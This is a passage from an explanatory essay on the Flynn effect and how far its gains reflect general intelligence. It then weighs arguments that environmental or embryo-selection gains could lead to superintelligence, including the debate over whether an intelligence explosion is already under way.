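They then ran the model 11 more times, each time allowing one subtest to gain more or less than its g-loading predicted. Eight of the 11 subtests did so. Seven of them departed from the prediction when the researchers compared children by date of birth:

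| Subtest | Gain above or below prediction, in IQ points per decade |
|---|---|
| Coding (matching symbols to numbers at speed) | +3.25 |
| Picture Arrangement | +3.20 |
| Picture Completion | +1.15 |
| Block Design | +1.05 |
| Similarities | −1.10 |
| Information | −1.90 |
| Vocabulary | −3.25 |

The result for Block Design was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The eighth subtest, Digit Span, departed from the prediction only when they compared editions of the test. Gains on Comprehension, Arithmetic and Object Assembly were in line with their g-loadings.

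Some of these departures are as large as the Flynn effect. Vocabulary usually has one of the highest g-loadings of the Wechsler subtests and Coding one of the lowest, so the pattern resembles the negative correlation te Nijenhuis and van der Flier found.

The 3.10-point figure is therefore weak evidence that g rose at that rate. It is how fast g would have had to rise if it accounted for all the gains in proportion to the loadings, and for most subtests it didn't. It is also almost the same as the children's full-scale IQ gain of 3.05 points a decade, so the general factor adds little information beyond the IQ score.

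The model also fitted poorly, with a comparative fit index of about 0.62, whereas researchers usually look for more than 0.95. Giangrande and colleagues think one reason is that the WISC measures separate verbal and performance abilities as well as g, which a single factor can't represent. They assumed measurement invariance without testing it, and they couldn't check for drift because they didn't have the answers to individual questions. The study is good evidence that scores rose across a wide range of tasks, but it is unclear how much of that rise was in g.

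### Gains and losses that passed the invariance test

Andrzejewski and colleagues compared 1,392 Austrians who took the same test battery in 2005, 2011 or 2018. Scores rose on every part, from 0.21 standard deviations on verbal comprehension to 0.91 on number series. The individual subtests met the strict standard of measurement invariance, which supports the claim that the particular abilities they measure rose.

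The support is weaker for 2005 to 2018 than for 2011 to 2018. The researchers had answers to individual questions only for 2011 and 2018, and the 2005 sample didn't match the population in age and sex. The gain of 0.91 standard deviations, almost 14 IQ points in 13 years, is fast enough to suggest that differences between the samples produced some of it.

In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) analysed a reasoning test that 19,474 fifteen-year-olds had taken alongside PISA. The students had 14 minutes for 16 problems, each a sequence of shapes with the last two missing. Performance fell by 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points a decade, depending on whether the researchers used estimated ability or raw scores. This test also met strict measurement invariance, with the fit index falling only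 from 0.968 to 0.964.

At least 70 per cent of that fall came between 2012 and 2018, when the test also moved from paper to computer. The invariance test would have detected a change that made some problems harder than others, but if working on a screen made all the problems harder to a similar degree, the model would show lower ability. The authors also suggest that smartphones may have displaced map reading, puzzles and drawing, but they had no data to test this. Because the students took only one kind of reasoning test, the result can't show whether g fell.

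### Are mental abilities drifting apart?

Researchers in Vienna have proposed that people are becoming more specialised. They compare the population to a decathlete who begins to train mainly for the javelin. The athlete's total score improves at first, but the javelin result becomes a worse guide to performance in the other nine events. If mental abilities have changed in a similar way, the correlations among them, from which g is calculated, should have weakened.

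The Austrian evidence for this is mixed. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (Oberleiter, Fries and colleagues, 2024) reported rising scores on every subtest and a statistically significant weakening of the correlations among them, by up to 7 per cent over as long as 19 years. In the sample that Andrzejewski and colleagues studied, the share of variance explained by a single factor fell from 90.8 to 89.2 per cent, a change small enough to be chance. Oberleiter and colleagues found no meaningful change in the small, selected group of Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers.

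Even a clear weakening of the correlations between people's results on different tests would not show that average g fell, because an average can rise while correlations weaken. Correlations can also weaken without abilities becoming more specialised. If the lowest scorers gain the most, the differences between people shrink, and smaller differences in general ability usually mean weaker correlations.

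### The dispute over "hollow" gains

Jensen came to regard gains that did not reflect g as hollow. Trudel (2025) summarises this view as scores increasing without an increase in the intelligence behind them. Armstrong and Woodley support it with the negative correlation and the failures of invariance that Wicherts and colleagues found.

The g factor matters because it makes a test result useful beyond the test. Among people of the same generation, someone with a high score on Raven's matrices will probably also do well at arithmetic, vocabulary and many tasks that no test includes. But if a later generation averages 20 points higher on matrices and no higher on arithmetic, its average member does not have all the advantages of someone who scored 20 points above average in the earlier generation.

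Flynn and others replied that, by the same standard, some obvious harms wouldn't count. Iodine deficiency, prenatal exposure to cocaine or alcohol, and brain injury all lower test performance in patterns that do not match g-loadings, and nobody calls that damage hollow. Giangrande and colleagues agree, for the same reason, that a gain can matter without matching g-loadings. The comparison shows that a change can be important without involving g, but not that the Flynn gains were important. The evidence that brain injury does harm comes largely from patients' lives outside the test room, and the Flynn gains would need similar evidence to show that they mattered. Flynn tried to explain what the gains were good for with his account of abstract thinking.

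Giangrande and colleagues also object to treating g as intelligence itself. The correlations that g summarises could have more than one origin. According to the theory of mutualism, separate abilities help one another develop. A child with a good memory learns more words, for example, and knowing more words makes reasoning easier. This would make the abilities correlated and produce a general factor in the data without any single underlying capacity. If mutualism is right, there may be no such capacity whose rise or fall the tests could have missed, but how many abilities improved, and by how much, is still a factual question.

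## What the rise implies for biological paths to superintelligence

The argument from malleability to superintelligence goes like this:

1. Average scores rose by about 30 points with little genetic change.
2. This was a rise in general intelligence.
3. The same causes can carry people far past the best minds of today.
4. So better environments could produce superintelligence.

Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?* says rising IQ scores suggest that future generations "will make us seem like dimwits".

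### Where the argument breaks down

The claim about genes holds up well. Scores rose and fell between Norwegian brothers much as they did across the population, and natural selection is far too slow to explain the rise. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, tracked a polygenic score for education in about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations a decade, and they thought the full genetic component could be falling two or three times as fast. Even if the same genes influenced education and IQ, the faster decline would lower IQ by only about 1 point a generation, while test scores in many countries were rising by about 9.

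Test scores rose, but it is much less certain that general intelligence (g) did. The gains were too uneven across subtests for g to explain them all, and nobody has a good estimate of its share. If g accounted for a third of the rise, the argument would start from a gain of 10 points instead of 30.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the causes of the Flynn effect can raise intelligence far above that of today's most intelligent people. Many of the likely causes correct a shortage, which can be done only once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of iodine in *Superintelligence* (2014). Severe deficiency lowers IQ by an average of about 12.5 points, and iodised salt prevents the loss for a few cents per person a year. But a child who already gets enough iodine gains nothing from more. Schooling has no sharp limit of this kind, but people can't keep adding years of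 it forever. A social multiplier would amplify any remaining improvements but wouldn't create new ones.

The argument also relies on a rise in the average to support a claim about the maximum. A gain of 30 points takes the average person to a level that about one person in 44 had already reached, which is well within the existing human range, while superintelligence is beyond it. If everyone had really become 30 points more intelligent, one person in 44 today would be as intelligent as the top one in 30,000 were a century ago, which is very hard to believe. Either the most able people gained much less than the average, or much of the gain was in something narrower than intelligence.

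### What Bostrom says about better environments

Bostrom expects modest gains from better nutrition, schooling and health, and smaller ones where people are already well fed and well taught. He doesn't make the argument from malleability, and writes, "We will certainly not achieve superintelligence by any of these means". He still thinks the gains are worth having because they help deprived people and add to the world's supply of talent. He also doubts that drugs would help much, because if a simple chemical could make a healthy brain much more intelligent, evolution would probably have found an equivalent already.

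His section on biological enhancement doesn't mention the Flynn effect, but he discusses it in an endnote to a later chapter to support his view that improvements in diet and public health have steeply diminishing returns. He writes that the end of the rise in countries such as Denmark and Norway fits this view but doesn't prove it, because a separate harmful influence could be cancelling a rise that would otherwise have continued. He also leaves open whether the rise was ever a gain in general intelligence.

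Katja Grace connected the Flynn effect to biological enhancement in *SRG 4* (2014), the notes for a reading group on the book at LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Grace listed the effect alongside research on supplements and genetics, and asked readers which explanation of it they preferred.

### How much embryo selection could add

Bostrom looks to genetics for large gains, particularly embryo selection, which uses genetic predictions of a trait to choose among embryos made by in vitro fertilization (IVF). In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) worked out what selection could achieve if the predictions were as good as possible.

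The possible gain from embryo selection depends on how much one couple's embryos differ in their genetic potential for IQ. The variance of IQ is 15 squared, or 225. Suppose that common genetic variants account for half of that, or 112.5, and that their effects add up. Half of this genetic variance lies between families and half between siblings, which leaves 56.25 among one couple's embryos. The square root, 7.5 points, is the standard deviation of the embryos' genetic potential.

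The gain is 7.5 points multiplied by the number of standard deviations by which the best of n embryos can be expected to exceed the average:

| Embryos | Expected best, in standard deviations | Gain if the score captures 50% of IQ variance | Gain if it captures 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 9.4 points |
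| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 12.2 points |

In embryo selection, each additional embryo soon adds little to the gain in IQ. Increasing the number of embryos from 10 to 100 adds about 7 points, and the next 900 embryos add less than 6.

The last column shows the gain when the predictions are worse. If a genetic score captures a share v of the IQ variance in the population, the standard deviation of its predictions among siblings is 15 × √(v/2), so the gain is proportional to √v. Weak scores are therefore more useful than they look, since one that captures a quarter as much variance still gives half the gain, but researchers have to quadruple the variance they can predict to double the gain.

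Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects of ordinary embryo selection over the next 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)".

### From 19 points to 100

Bostrom relies on iterated embryo selection to get much further. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carl Shulman first described the current form of the idea in 2009. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. Each round might take six months or less, so ten generations could fit into a few years.

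Bostrom estimates that choosing the best of ten embryos in each of ten generations would add less than 130 IQ points, and he uses "100+" for iterated embryo selection in his scenarios. He thinks the average person conceived this way might equal or somewhat exceed the most intelligent person who has ever lived. He also thinks biological enhancement could probably produce at least a weak form of superintelligence.

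There are good reasons to doubt the 100 points. A score of 200 would occur in about one person in 77 billion, which is too rare for any publisher to set norms, so it is unclear what mental abilities it would represent. The genetic scores come from people in the ordinary range, where adding up small effects works fairly well. Nobody knows whether the effects would still add up in a genome with far more favourable variants than any living person has. Bostrom similarly acknowledges that in a genome cleared of harmful mutations, parts that evolved to work with less efficient partners might overshoot.

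The best reason to take iterated embryo selection seriously is that plant and animal breeders have moved some traits far beyond their original range. But breeders can measure each generation before choosing the parents of the next, while iterated selection would go through ten generations before anyone was old enough to be tested. Most genetic scores rely on markers near the variants that affect a trait. Each round of genetic reshuffling separates some markers from those variants, so the laboratory would increasingly be selecting for errors in the score. Researchers could update the score between rounds, but only with data from people who were less and less like the embryos.

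The laboratory steps have also taken longer than predicted. Bostrom cites the Hinxton Group, an international group of stem cell researchers and ethicists, which predicted in 2008 that eggs and sperm made from human stem cells would be available within ten years. In 2026, SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* still described lab-made eggs and sperm as a priority for the future.

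### What embryo selection offers now

Real gains are much smaller than the ceilings in the table. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen put the upper bound for the best of ten embryos at about 9 IQ points, since common variants seemed to explain a third of the variance. With the best polygenic score available in 2016, the gain was about 3 points. Branwen then allowed for how few usable embryos IVF produces and how many of them fail, which cut the expected gain to between 0.39 and 0.68 points.

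The scores have improved since then. The geneticist Sasha Gusev, in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates that they predict 4.9 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, and 14 per cent at most. The within-family figure is the relevant one because a couple's embryos all share the same family, while a score can predict differences between strangers partly by picking up differences in their families' circumstances. Gusev also points out that when people marry partners with similar traits, their embryos can be more alike genetically, which leaves less variation to select from.

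If about half of the variance in IQ lies within families, Gusev's figure of 4.9 per cent implies that choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 3.6 IQ points, and the best of five about 2.7. At 14 per cent, the gains would be about 6.1 and 4.6 points. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the company Heliospect told prospective customers to expect more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. That claim isn't absurd, but it depends on Gusev's most favourable figure and assumes that any of the ten embryos could become a healthy baby.

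EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026) reports that another company, Herasight, has screened hundreds of embryos for private customers and sells a test meant to predict IQ. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine and other professional bodies say this kind of screening is not ready for clinical use. Nobody selected this way is yet old enough to take an adult intelligence test, so the companies' figures and the independent ones are still predictions.

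Parents who select for IQ give up some of the chance to select for anything else, because the embryo with the highest predicted IQ usually won't be the one that ranks highest for health. Herasight says most customers gain one to four years of healthy life by choosing with its longevity index. When Scott Alexander tried the index on a set of twenty embryos for *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, the healthiest embryo gained 1.66 years.

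### How the Flynn effect compares with selection

| | Flynn effect | Embryo selection now | Iterated embryo selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 30 points in a century | Perhaps 3 to 6 points for the best of ten, before IVF losses | 100 points or more on paper |
| Speed | About 3 points a decade | One step per generation | A few years in the laboratory, then about 20 years of growing up |
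| Who gains | Most of the population | Children born through IVF with selection | Children born from the selected cell lines |
| Cause | Changes in environment | Choice among one couple's embryos | Repeated choice and recombination |
| Do children inherit the gain? | Not through genes | In part | In part |
| Relation to g | Uneven, and often weaker on the most g-loaded tests | Depends on the score, and untested in adults | Unknown |

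Embryo selection would barely raise a country's average IQ. If 10 per cent of parents used it and their children gained 4 points each, the average would rise by 0.4 points. The Flynn effect added about 9 points in a generation because it reached nearly everyone. Selection could matter more at the very top, because a small rise in a group's average greatly increases the number of people above a high threshold.

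The genetic gain would last longer than an environmental one. A person with a genetic advantage of 4 points who has children with an unselected partner passes on 2 points on average, regardless of changes in schooling. A society has to recreate an environmental gain for every generation, and the falls in test scores in Denmark and Norway suggest that it can fail to do so.

Selection might also raise g more reliably. If the most g-loaded subtests are also the most heritable, as Armstrong and Woodley argue, a good genetic score for IQ should mostly predict g. But many of the studies behind such scores measured years of education, and people stay in school for many reasons besides intelligence. A couple who used such a score might get a child who is more persistent or conventional but only slightly more intelligent.

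Embryo selection needs genetic differences among a couple's embryos and a way to predict their effects. The Flynn effect shows that IQ scores can rise a long way without any change in those differences, so it does not support the estimates of what selection could do.

### Is an intelligence explosion already under way?

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an intelligence explosion. Some writers think this explosion has already begun, with human culture and machines improving each other, and that the Flynn effect is part of it.

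Tim Tyler made this claim in 2011, in the LessWrong comments on *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* by Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2011). Branwen asked why Tyler thought the Flynn effect was still operating in well-off populations, and pointed to 30 years of American data on very able pupils, whose mathematics scores had risen somewhat while their verbal scores fell. Tyler conceded that the Flynn effect would not continue forever, and explained that by "effective intelligence" he mostly meant people together with their computers. His claim therefore no longer depended on IQ, so Branwen won that part of the argument.

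In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler argues that people and machines already form a system that improves itself, since no one could design a modern processor without computers. Vinding (2020) makes the same point in *When Machines Improve Machines* about companies such as Intel, where teams use computers to build better computers. Kevin Meyer's *The Intelligence Explosion* describes a recent paper in Science in which James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas also argue that an intelligence explosion may already be under way.

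They are right that such a loop exists, but it could speed up, run at a steady rate or die away, and only the first would be an explosion. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection in 1998 in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Hanson noted that IQ scores had risen steadily without accelerating, and that computers had made engineers more effective without accelerating progress in chips, because the design problems got harder too. Yudkowsky replied that these examples lacked positive feedback. He wrote that the Flynn effect improves brains but not the process that produces better brains.

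Yudkowsky's distinction is important, though he overstated it. Better-educated parents and teachers probably do help produce better-educated children, and the Dickens-Flynn model includes this kind of feedback, but its gains level off.

In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, antigonus stated the condition for an intelligence explosion more precisely. Let f(x, y) be the difficulty, for a mind with an IQ of x, of creating one with an IQ of y. An explosion requires f(x, x + 1) to fall fairly quickly as x rises, so that each further point is easier to add than the last. Being better at reaching a fixed target isn't enough, because the target rises with the mind's own IQ. The Flynn effect is no evidence that this condition holds for humans, because the gains slowed as scores rose.

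Machines may meet the condition even if people don't, and they are certainly improving faster. Bostrom allowed five to ten years to gather enough genetic data, ten years for many parents to take up embryo selection, and 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up, so he concluded that genetic enhancement was unlikely to have much effect on society before the middle of the century. He also thought enhanced people might help to build advanced AI. But by late 2026, AI systems had already settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while a child born from an embryo selected that December won't turn 20 until 2047.
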